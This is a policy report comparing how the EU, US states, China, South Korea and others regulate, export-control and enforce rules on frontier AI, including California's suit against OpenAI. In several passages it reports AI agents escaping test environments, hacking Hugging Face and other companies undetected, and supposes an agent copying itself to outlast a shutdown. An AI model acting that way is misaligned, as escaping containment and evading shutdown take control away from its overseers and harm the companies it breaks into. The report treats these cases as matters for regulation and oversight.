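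The process is much more predictable than the American letter, and a company can challenge the result in the EU's courts. But it may be slow. The Act has no general-purpose equivalent of a 24-hour emergency order, so a model that helps people break into computers could do a lot of damage while officials evaluate it. The Commission's power covers only the EU market, so a developer could withdraw a model from Europe and continue to sell it elsewhere.

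Chinese officials can refuse a launch through the security assessment and filing that most public chatbots need. The rules call this a filing rather than a licence, but a company can't lawfully launch the service until officials accept it. American policy has a similar gap between name and practice, although in China the duty is binding and companies know roughly what the tests contain. Chinese officials can also order a company to suspend a service after a serious breach.

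In the UK, the AI Security Institute tests models under agreements with their developers. This can work well while companies want the institute's expertise, and it avoids long arguments about access. But if the institute found that a new model could help an amateur make a pathogen and the developer still wanted to release it, the institute could only advise against the release. To block it, ministers would have to look for a power in another law, such as export control.

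### Chips, model weights and remote access

Export law is easiest to apply to chips because they are physical objects, only a few companies can make the best ones, and training a frontier model takes many thousands of them. Since October 2022, the United States has required licences for sending advanced AI chips to China. The rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so a factory in Taiwan can't ship those chips to China without a licence either.

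Even chips are hard to track after sale. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the alleged diversion of its chips to China through a company called Megaspeed.

In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to extend export controls to AI models. Its AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted open-weight models. The rule also sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy chips with few restrictions, most other countries faced limits on how much computing power they could import, and countries under arms embargoes faced the strictest controls.

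The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind and replace it. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* set out several possibilities, including worldwide licensing without tiers and narrower controls on places where smugglers are active. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 fell below the old threshold for weights, so reviving it would miss some leading models.

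Someone can also use a model or a chip without receiving it. A researcher in Shanghai who sends questions to a model in California gets only the answers, while the weights stay on the American server. US officials have traditionally treated renting out computing power as a service, not as an export of the chips. Mayer Brown calls the June action unprecedented because it covered providing access to models as well as the models themselves. If the government applied that approach broadly, cloud companies might have to check the nationality of millions of users.

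Under US law, showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, which is known as a "deemed export". A laboratory may therefore need a licence to share such technology with a foreign engineer working in San Francisco. When Lutnick withdrew the June controls, the withdrawal expressly covered deemed exports.

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation also covers software and technology sent electronically, including files made available to people outside the EU. A German company would need an authorisation to put controlled software on a server for customers in Brazil. The control list, as updated in November 2025, includes advanced chips and computers but has no separate entry for the weights of general-purpose models. Officials could try to control weights under the rules on items intended for weapons, but these depend on what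 the exporter knows or what officials have told it about the buyer's plans. National authorities issue most authorisations, and a member state can add its own controls for public security, so the rules a developer faces may differ between France and Poland.

China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers dual-use goods, technologies, services and related technical data. As in the United States, giving a controlled item to a foreign person can count as an export. The government can also impose temporary controls, for up to two years at a time, on items not on its control list. A separate catalogue of restricted technologies has included some personalised recommendation algorithms since 2020, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok. However, China often chooses not to restrict exports of AI, and Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best language models.

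That choice limits what other governments can achieve, because a country gains little by stopping its own companies from exporting a model if a similar one is free to download. Blocking the export mainly delays others' access to similar capabilities, and the length of the delay depends on how far the best open models are behind the blocked one.

### Distillation

Export control is also poorly suited to stopping distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. In an advisory of 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

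In a simplified case, a company opens thousands of accounts with an American chatbot, asks it millions of programming questions and trains its own model on the answers, without ever obtaining the chatbot's weights. Each answer may be harmless on its own, so none looks like an export that needs a licence. Together, the answers are valuable because they show how the stronger model solves problems.

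Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the US in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Developers everywhere do use it, often to make smaller versions of their own models, and it isn't illegal in itself. The US objects to distillation without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models, and a company that uses false accounts to do so is probably breaking its contract.

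It is harder to say how much distillation has helped China. One unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither claim comes with a measurement. A fair test would compare two models that differ only in whether their training included outputs from American models, but outsiders don't have the data to do this.

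The remedies all have drawbacks. American developers can block suspicious accounts, but the company doing the copying can open new ones through intermediaries. The government could require a licence for remote access from China, as the June letter did for all foreigners, but this would also shut out ordinary users and might not stop a company with servers in a third country.

### California's shutdown duty

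SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that was vetoed, would have required developers to have a way to shut down a model in place before they started training it. It would not have let officials shut the model down themselves. A "full shutdown" meant stopping the training run and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that someone else had downloaded or stolen. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, for instance if a power company relied on the model.

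Governor Newsom wrote in his veto message that regulation should rest on "empirical evidence and science", as quoted by the R Street Institute. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state legislators then moved towards transparency, partly in response to the controversy over the vetoed bill. SB 53 does not include a shutdown requirement.

Newsom returned to the idea on 18 September 2026 in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order refers to apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI, and to AI agents that had hacked other companies, sometimes undetected for months. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) connects the change to incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments. These incidents are the kind of evidence Newsom had said was missing in 2024, at least for the claim that developers can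 lose control of a model.

The order told state agencies to recommend by 16 November whether a law could usefully require a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an independent organisation regularly checking that it works. Despite some headlines, the order doesn't itself require anyone to build one. The independent check would be an important addition to SB 1047, because a developer may believe it can stop every copy of a model and discover in an emergency that it can't. For example, an agent that has copied itself to another company's computers may keep running after the developer turns off its own servers.

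Turning the recommendations into law will take time. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that California bills usually take effect the following January, and that an earlier date generally needs a two-thirds vote. Moses expects some version of a kill switch to pass, but notes that AI companies tend to oppose letting the government order a shutdown. A duty to maintain a switch may therefore be easier to pass than a power for officials to use it.

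### Federal bills in December 2026

Members of Congress have proposed much stronger powers. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September on Kennedy's plan and two other AI bills, none of which had a date for a vote. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a separate draft that would let the government block models but also override state AI laws.

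By 4 December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills on frontier models, none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

| Bill | Stage | Rule before release | Who evaluates models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Revised proposal | No binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
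| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Announced on 3 December | Government approval | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Discussion draft | Government safety standards; the Commerce Secretary can block release | Government staff inside the companies |

Schiff's bill (announced in Targeted News Service) is the only one of the three with a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues write that it would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. It would also give companies a law to rely on when they disagree with officials.

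The FRONTIER Act started as a bipartisan bill with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, whom LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists. The July version has the most detailed emergency power, set out in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

1. The Commerce Secretary makes a preliminary finding that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
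2. A provisional order can restrict the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days.
3. A final order needs a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. Renewing it requires a new finding.
4. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to a federal court in Washington.

The July bill would have made this the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still have said that an export control was about diversion, so the bill might not have prevented another letter like the one to Anthropic. The bill would also have blocked new state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The revised version no longer blocks stronger state laws on these subjects.

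The SAFE AI Act would give officials broader control. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI development. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the emergency authority as a "targeted" power for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The Secretary would get that authority almost immediately, but most of the Act would take effect after 18 months.

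The bills would have handled Fable 5 differently. Under the July FRONTIER Act, Lutnick would have needed to find an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and a report of a jailbreak might not have been enough to show that. The MONITOR Act would have moved the argument to the weeks before release, when no customer depended on the model. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators might have found the jailbreak themselves while Anthropic could still fix it.

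## Do civilian AI laws reach military use?

Civilian AI laws mostly leave out systems that only armed forces or security agencies use. But armies buy much of their AI from companies that also have civilian customers, and in the EU a product sold to both has to meet the civilian rules. National defence policy and the law of war govern how soldiers then use the product.

### What the exclusions say

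Article 2 of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems that public bodies or private companies sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It also excludes foreign systems that never enter the EU market if people in the EU use their output only for those purposes. The Act does not affect member states' powers over national security.

The exclusion for military products mentions AI systems but not general-purpose models. A developer that sells a language model to both the public and a defence ministry therefore keeps its duties for that model, such as assessing systemic risk.

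Article 4 of South Korea's AI Basic Act covers the Act's scope, according to the official contents list from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026). The Act doesn't apply to AI that is developed and used only for national defence or national security and is specified by presidential decree. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes an exception for national-security systems "or those designated by presidential decree", as if either condition were enough. The Korean text requires both, so a defence contractor has to check the decree as well as its customer's purpose.

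The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3 entirely excludes "matters relating to national defence". Countries also don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, but those activities must still respect international law, including human rights.

In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou finds the AI convention's exclusion of national security hard to justify, since the European Convention on Human Rights has no such exclusion. Someone spied on by an intelligence agency using AI could therefore still bring a human-rights case, even if the AI convention didn't apply.

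### A drone that goes from a farm to an army

In a hypothetical case, a Spanish company makes AI navigation software for crop-spraying drones. The software recognises trees, power lines and people and steers around them. The company sells it to farmers and later to an army.

1. **The company develops the software.** The AI Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not tests in real conditions, such as flights over a working farm. A new Article 60a lets member states allow such tests for high-risk AI in products like drones.
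2. **Farmers buy it.** The software is now within the Act. It probably counts as a safety component, because people could get hurt if it failed. If the drone also needs an outside safety assessment, the software is high-risk.
3. **An army buys the same software.** The army's military use is outside the Act, whether or not it modifies the software. The company still has its civilian duties, because farmers are still customers.
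4. **The company starts marketing one product to both groups.** The product as a whole has to comply with the Act, but the army can still use it for military purposes.
5. **The company makes a separate version only for armed forces.** This version, which can fly when an enemy jams satellite signals, is outside the Act. The company may need an export licence to sell it abroad.
6. **The army lends the military version to a charity.** After a flood, the charity uses the drones to deliver medicine. The Act now applies, even if the loan is temporary, and the charity must make sure that the software complies.

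The rules for the last four steps come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, part of the Act's preamble. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) repeat them and call a product with both kinds of purpose a "dual use" system. They add that the user should check compliance before changing the system's purpose. This could be hard for the charity, since the manufacturer never had to write the civilian documentation for its military version. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the exclusion means.

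In the second step, high-risk status has limited direct effect on drones. The 2024 version of Annex I, reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, lists them under EU aviation law, and only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly to high-risk AI in products listed there. Instead, the European Commission has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) starts the high-risk rules for AI in Annex I products on 2 August 2028.

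The exclusion makes a much bigger difference for facial recognition. The AI Act bans police from using it in real time in public places, with narrow exceptions such as preventing a terrorist attack. The Act doesn't apply when an intelligence agency uses the same cameras and software to gather intelligence.

### The Atlantic Council's comparison

*Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (Cheverton, 2025) compares civil AI rules in five jurisdictions for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. It describes the law in early 2025, before the American state laws on frontier models.

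| Jurisdiction | Civil AI rules in early 2025 | Defence and national security |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Mostly voluntary at federal level, with some state laws | Separate federal frameworks |
| United Kingdom | Powers of existing regulators | Separate military and intelligence frameworks |
| European Union | Binding AI Act | Outside the Act, although policing is inside |
| China | Binding rules for services to the public | Not covered, and unlikely to be |
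| Singapore | Existing regulators and voluntary guidance | No published framework |

The last column looks similar for all five, but the reasons differ. The EU has little power over its members' armed forces, while China's rules don't bind the Chinese government at all. Singapore has no published framework, but it set up a separate digital military service in 2022 and has used AI in exercises.

Cheverton argues that civil regulation can still affect defence by changing which products are on the market, through court rulings, and by adding costs or security risks. The evidence is stronger for some of these routes than for others.

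If a regulator broke up a supplier, an army might lose a product it relied on. Cheverton points to the UK's competition authority, which was gaining the power to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court. It was also reviewing Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic, but had ended both reviews by March 2025 after finding that its merger powers didn't apply. Cheverton also mentions Apple, which withheld AI features from European users because of regulation. None of these examples involves an army losing access to a product.

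The argument about courts is stronger, although the best evidence for it comes from Vogiatzoglou. Cheverton predicts lawsuits under the EU AI Act over police use of AI, which could affect the military because police and armed forces increasingly use similar technology. Vogiatzoglou cites a judgment, *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), in which the EU's Court of Justice held that the national-security exception covers only purely governmental activity. EU law can apply if a government makes private companies take part. The AI Act's exclusion covers private companies too, so Vogiatzoglou thinks it may conflict with the court's rulings. However, the 2020 case was about communications data, and the court might treat AI products differently.

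Cheverton gives no figures for the costs. One suggested risk is that a public register of AI models could help an enemy find out which commercial models a military system uses, even if the military system isn't on the register. This is plausible, but the study cites no case of it. Vogiatzoglou argues that companies supplying both police and security agencies will need at least two versions of their products, one that complies with the AI Act and one that doesn't. This overstates the need, because under Recital 24 a security agency can use the compliant version. A company needs a second version only if the agency wants something that the Act forbids or makes impractical.

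Civil rules can also save armies money. Cheverton recommends that armies adopt civilian technical standards and risk-assessment tools where possible, partly because military and civilian aircraft may have to share airspace.

Primer AI, which sells AI software to defence and intelligence agencies, sponsored the study. The Atlantic Council says the authors alone are responsible for the conclusions. The study is still written mostly from the perspective of defence buyers and suppliers, with more on how civil rules might hinder them than on whether the exclusions leave people unprotected.

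### American and Chinese military policy

In the United States, the main policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person doesn't have to approve every shot, so a defensive gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself can comply if people have decided when and where to switch it on. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

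President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024. Its accompanying framework resembles the EU's AI Act. It bans a short list of uses, including some in the chain of decisions for firing nuclear weapons, and requires more oversight for a longer list of "high-impact" uses. Agencies must also assess risks before using a system. Cheverton doubted that the resemblance to the EU law would appeal to Trump.

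The Trump administration has focused more on removing limits. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" terms into the department's AI contracts. These terms prevent suppliers from forbidding lawful uses, including some autonomous weapons. That makes the department's own directive more important, but the department can rewrite it without Congress.

China has said much less about how its armed forces may use AI. At United Nations talks in 2018, it proposed a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Gregory Allen, an American defence analyst whom Cheverton quotes, called its definition of these weapons "bizarrely narrow". Among other things, a weapon had to be impossible to stop once it had started, so an army could avoid the ban by adding an off switch, even if nobody ever used it. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China called more generally for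 weapons to remain under human control. Neither that phrase nor the American one about "appropriate levels" of judgment specifies how much control is enough. For example, an officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets is involved in the decision, but may have no real chance to notice a mistake.

The two countries also disagree about international commitments. By early 2024, 47 countries had endorsed a political declaration on responsible military AI promoted by the US, but China, Russia and Iran had not. The declaration isn't legally binding and doesn't restrict which kinds of AI weapons a country can develop. According to the White House, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping did agree on a narrower point at a November 2024 meeting, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

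### The law of war

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, applies to AI weapons as to any others. Attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians and take precautions to spare civilians. They must not attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage.

These rules would matter if the army in the earlier example used the farm software to find targets. The software can recognise a person in a field, but it was not designed to tell a soldier from a farm worker. A commander who treated everyone it detected as a target would break the rule on distinguishing civilians, even though the software was suitable for avoiding people.

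Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires countries to check whether new weapons would be legal. China is a party to the protocol. The US is not, but its defence department reviews weapons under its own policy. Governments conduct their own reviews and rarely publish them, so outsiders can't easily check how well the reviews deal with AI. The law of armed conflict also doesn't cover most peacetime uses, such as an intelligence agency monitoring its own country's citizens.

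### Should civilian laws exclude the military?

Supporters of the EU's exclusion of military AI have a strong legal argument. The EU's founding treaty leaves national security to member states, and Recital 24 of the AI Act adds that international law is a better framework for the use of lethal force. Secrecy is another reason for the exclusion, since an incident report that helps civilian engineers fix a navigation fault could also help an enemy bring down a drone.

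Critics reply that the exclusion leaves some of the most dangerous uses of AI without specific rules. The Elcano Royal Institute found that autonomous weapons are one of the gaps in the AI Act. Vogiatzoglou worries more about governments stretching "national security" to cover ordinary policing or border control. EU countries have no common definition of the term, and some have already used it to avoid scrutiny over the phone spyware Pegasus. Data-protection law helps somewhat, particularly when an agency gets personal data from a private company, but it does little about weapons that don't use personal data.

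The EU can't regulate its members' armies because military matters are left to the states, but that is no reason for the members not to pass laws of their own. Secrecy is a good reason to keep military systems off a public register, but a government can still have someone with security clearance check them. The UK already does something similar for surveillance. A Technology Advisory Panel within the office of its Investigatory Powers Commissioner advises on how new technologies affect covert investigations.

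## How are the rules enforced?

The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. California can seek at most $1 million per violation of its frontier AI law, and Japan's AI statute includes no fines for companies. Most of these powers are so new that officials have barely used them. The most important American case so far, California's suit against OpenAI, relies on older laws about unfair business practices and public nuisance, and no court has decided it.

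### Who can inspect, order and fine

| Jurisdiction | Who enforces | What they can inspect | What they can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | European Commission, through its AI Office | Documents and the model itself, including source code | Risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| EU, bans and high-risk systems | National authorities | Documents, training data and sometimes source code | Correction, withdrawal or recall |
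| California | Attorney General; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports | Incident reports and risk summaries; more by subpoena | Nothing under SB 53, but courts can order changes under other laws |
| New York, from January 2027 | Attorney General; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Incident reports, risk summaries and ownership details | Changes through a court, under general state law |
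| Illinois, from January 2027 | Attorney General; the state's emergency management agency | The same, plus redacted audit reports from 2028 | Changes through a court, under general state law |
| China | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and its local offices | Training data sources, labelling rules and algorithms | Correction or suspension of a service |
| South Korea | Ministry of Science and ICT | Documents and business premises | Correction or suspension |
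| Japan | A headquarters led by the prime minister, with the ministries | Information that companies agree to provide | Nothing; it gives guidance and advice |

The Commission has the strongest inspection powers over frontier models. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand documents and information, and a company that gives a misleading answer risks the same 3% fine as one that breaks a main duty. National authorities enforce the rest of the Act. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that this split requires coordination and well-resourced institutions as well as a good legal text.

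American state officials mostly depend on what companies send them. California's SB 53 gives no one the power to enter a laboratory or test a model. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has more general investigative powers, which he used to subpoena OpenAI on 30 September 2026 (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He now alleges that the company replied with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If so, a subpoena is a slow way to find out what happened inside a company, because officials may have to go to court to get a fuller answer.

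Illinois will have annual audits from 2028, but the text from the Illinois General Assembly entitles officials only to a redacted copy of each audit report. The developer makes the redactions, so it could redact a passage about a security weakness that officials would want to read. Another clause protects unredacted reports "in the possession of" officials from public disclosure, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some of them, but they did not specify how.

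New York's new office can write rules to implement the whole law, whereas California's agency has no such broad power, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The office belongs to a department that has regulated cybersecurity in finance for almost a decade. Large developers will have to register with it, name their main owners and pay a share of its running costs. Illinois has a similar register. These registers give officials a list of the companies that should be reporting to them. Both states can charge $1,000 a day for failing to file, after notice and a hearing, as Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) shows for New York.

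All three state laws give smaller frontier developers some duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents, but the main penalty sections apply only to a "large frontier developer". A smaller company that hid an incident would be breaking the law, but the state would have to look for a penalty in another law, such as its consumer-protection law.

South Korea's penalties are even narrower. Article 43 of its AI Basic Act allows fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) if a company fails to tell users that they are dealing with AI where the Act requires this, fails to appoint a required local representative, or ignores an order to stop or correct a violation. A developer that fails to assess a powerful model's risks can be fined only if it then disobeys a ministry order to do so.

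Japan has to rely on publicity instead of fines. The government can investigate a harmful use of AI and publish its findings. That publicity may matter a good deal to a company that sells to Japanese banks or ministries, but it matters less to a foreign developer with few Japanese customers.

### When the powers begin

The EU's rules start in stages, and an amending law, the Digital Omnibus (Regulation 2026/1744), has moved some of the dates. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply.

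| EU rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged; new bans on abusive images from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to investigate and fine their developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
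| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus therefore delayed the Annex III duties by 16 months and those for Annex I products by 12. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) attributes the delay to pressure from industry and concern that the supporting technical frameworks weren't ready. Companies' complaint about the frameworks was reasonable, since many planned to use technical standards to show that they complied, and European standards bodies were late in finishing them. But the delay means that people affected by AI hiring tools will wait longer for the Act's protection.

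The delay did not apply to frontier models. From August 2025 to August 2026, developers of new frontier models had legal duties but the Commission could not fine them for a breach, so the absence of fines in that period does not show whether developers complied. The year gave both sides time to prepare.

South Korea's Act took effect on 22 January 2026, but the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. During that period, the ministry planned to investigate only exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious human-rights violations.

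California has been able to seek penalties since 1 January 2026. New York can enforce its whole law from 1 January 2027. Illinois can punish a failure to report an incident from January 2027, but it can't punish a missing safety framework or audit until 2028.

### The largest fine for a $50 billion company

Suppose a developer had $50 billion in worldwide revenue last year. The table gives the largest fine it could face under each law.

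| Law | Largest fine | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | $1.5 billion | 3% of worldwide annual revenue |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | $3.5 billion | 7% of worldwide annual revenue |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Fixed maximum |
| New York and Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Fixed maximum |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | About $1.5 million | 10 million yuan |
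| South Korea's AI Basic Act | About $20,000 | 30 million won |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | None | No penalties for companies |

For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the EU maximum of 3% is $1.5 billion, or about eleven days' revenue. California's maximum, $1 million, is about ten and a half minutes' revenue. The gap is smaller for small companies, even though the EU limit can be a larger share of their revenue. Article 101 of the AI Act sets the limit at 3% of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed sum applies to any developer with less than €500 million in revenue. For a developer with €100 million, the maximum is 15% of revenue.

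The figures for New York come from Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, where both are maximums. DWT describes fines "starting at $1 million", which would make the law much harsher than it is. An earlier version of California's SB 53 had a maximum of $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, but legislators cut it to $1 million.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the EU punishes the same conduct 1,500 times as severely as California. The Californian limit applies to each violation, and a company can commit several. If a large developer missed all four of its quarterly risk summaries in a year and a court treated each as a separate violation, it would face up to $4 million in California. In New York it would face up to

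$1 million + 3 × $3 million = $10 million.

The two laws also punish different things. The EU can fine a developer for lacking a copyright policy, which SB 53 doesn't require. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework, even if the developer promised more in it than the EU would have required.

The procedures also differ. The Commission decides on a fine itself, and the company can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission has to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, keep the fine proportionate, and take into account any commitments the company made under a code of practice. In California, only the Attorney General can bring a case, and a judge sets the amount according to how serious the violation was. Under either system, a company could pay less than the maximum.

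Losing access to a market can cost a company more than a fine. If the $50 billion company earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, withdrawing its models there for two months would cost it about $1.7 billion in sales, more than the largest fine for a general-purpose model. Officials in China can suspend a service, which for a company with mostly Chinese customers would be much worse than losing 10 million yuan.

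Other laws can add to the penalties a company faces. China's Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 5% of the previous year's turnover, and in 2022 the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) under that law and two others. California's suit against OpenAI shows how older laws can also add to penalties in the United States.

### California's case against OpenAI

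California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in a San Francisco court on 16 November 2026. The case is about the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the website for sharing AI models. His office announced the suit in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

The California Attorney General's Office cites two laws on the title page of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The law on public nuisance covers interference with rights that a community shares, and the state has traditionally used it against things like pollution. The title page doesn't cite SB 53, perhaps because, as Pho reported, that law did not cover the hack. According to the copy of the statute in AGORA, SB 53 expressly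 leaves companies' duties under other laws in place, so a company can't use it as a defense in a case like this.

Some of the facts are undisputed. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that experimental models had got around the controls separating them from the internet and had compromised parts of its own research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face said the intruders accessed five customer datasets.

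The rest is allegation, though some of it is very specific. The complaint describes an attack by hundreds of agents over two and a half days, and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. It argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI removed safeguards from its experimental models and tested them in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it had them under control. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint also says that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. A court may find that the two counts used different definitions, or that the public was misled.

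*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) includes OpenAI's reply to the suit. A spokesperson said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He also said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and shared information with Bonta's office. His claim about sharing information contradicts the complaint's allegation that the company "thwarted" the investigation.

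The state wants up to $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant. At that maximum, 400 violations by one defendant would equal SB 53's $1 million. Courts have counted violations of the Unfair Competition Law generously. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson in a case about misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 per violation. How a court would count here is unclear, because a false statement on a website that millions of people could read might be one violation or many.

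The orders Bonta is seeking may matter more than the money. He wants the court to make OpenAI end the alleged practices, remove the danger to the public and give up profits from the violations. A judge could, for instance, require better isolation for tests of models with hacking skills. Such an order would come close to the safety rules that California's legislators chose not to include in SB 53, but it would bind only OpenAI and would depend on a judge's understanding of a very technical subject.

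SB 53 has led to an accusation but no known penalty. In February, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without following its own safety framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI said it believed it had complied, and that a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in the framework. Only the Attorney General can bring a case under SB 53.

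The dispute shows how hard it could be to fine a company for breaking its own plan. If a framework is ambiguous, the company can interpret it in its own favor after the event, and the state has to prove that interpretation wrong.

The federal government could prevent some of this enforcement. DWT considers the New York and California laws prime targets for the challenges President Trump called for in his December 2025 order. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. An executive order alone can't override it, so the government would need a new statute or a successful lawsuit.

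### Action in China and the EU

China has a longer public record of enforcement, at least on labelling. Its rules require visible labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. According to Mills, the CAC told local authorities in April 2026 to act against apps that failed to meet these rules, including Jianying, Maoxiang and Jimeng AI. The authorities issued warnings and orders to correct the problem. Unlike the claims in California's complaint, these are findings by a regulator, but no independent court reviewed them first.

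None of these sanctions concerned weapons or hacking. A missing label on a video may help someone spread a hoax, but we can infer little from the sanctions about how Chinese officials would treat a model that helped someone culture a pathogen.

China also does much of its enforcement before launch. If officials reject a company's filing or ask for changes, that decision never appears in a list of penalties. A comparison that counted only fines would therefore underestimate how much control China has over its developers.

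In the EU, no fine under Article 101 was publicly known by early December 2026, four months after the power to impose them began. The AI Office can question developers in private, so the lack of known fines doesn't prove that it has been inactive. The Commission has said that for companies that signed the Code of Practice, it will focus on whether they follow the Code. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so the Commission will probably request more information from them about how they comply with duties not covered by a chapter they signed.

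The Commission has also used other laws. In January 2026 it opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act into how the social network X had deployed xAI's chatbot, Grok, after people used Grok to make sexualised images of real people. That law covers large online platforms, so it could apply to Grok on X but not to a similar standalone model from a small company.

### Does China enforce selectively?

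Chun and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Chinese officials informally give small AI companies more leeway than large ones. The April sanctions fit this account, since all three named apps belong to ByteDance, which created TikTok. But the sanctions fit other explanations just as well. For example, ByteDance's apps are among the most widely used in China, so missing labels on them would affect more people and officials would notice them sooner.

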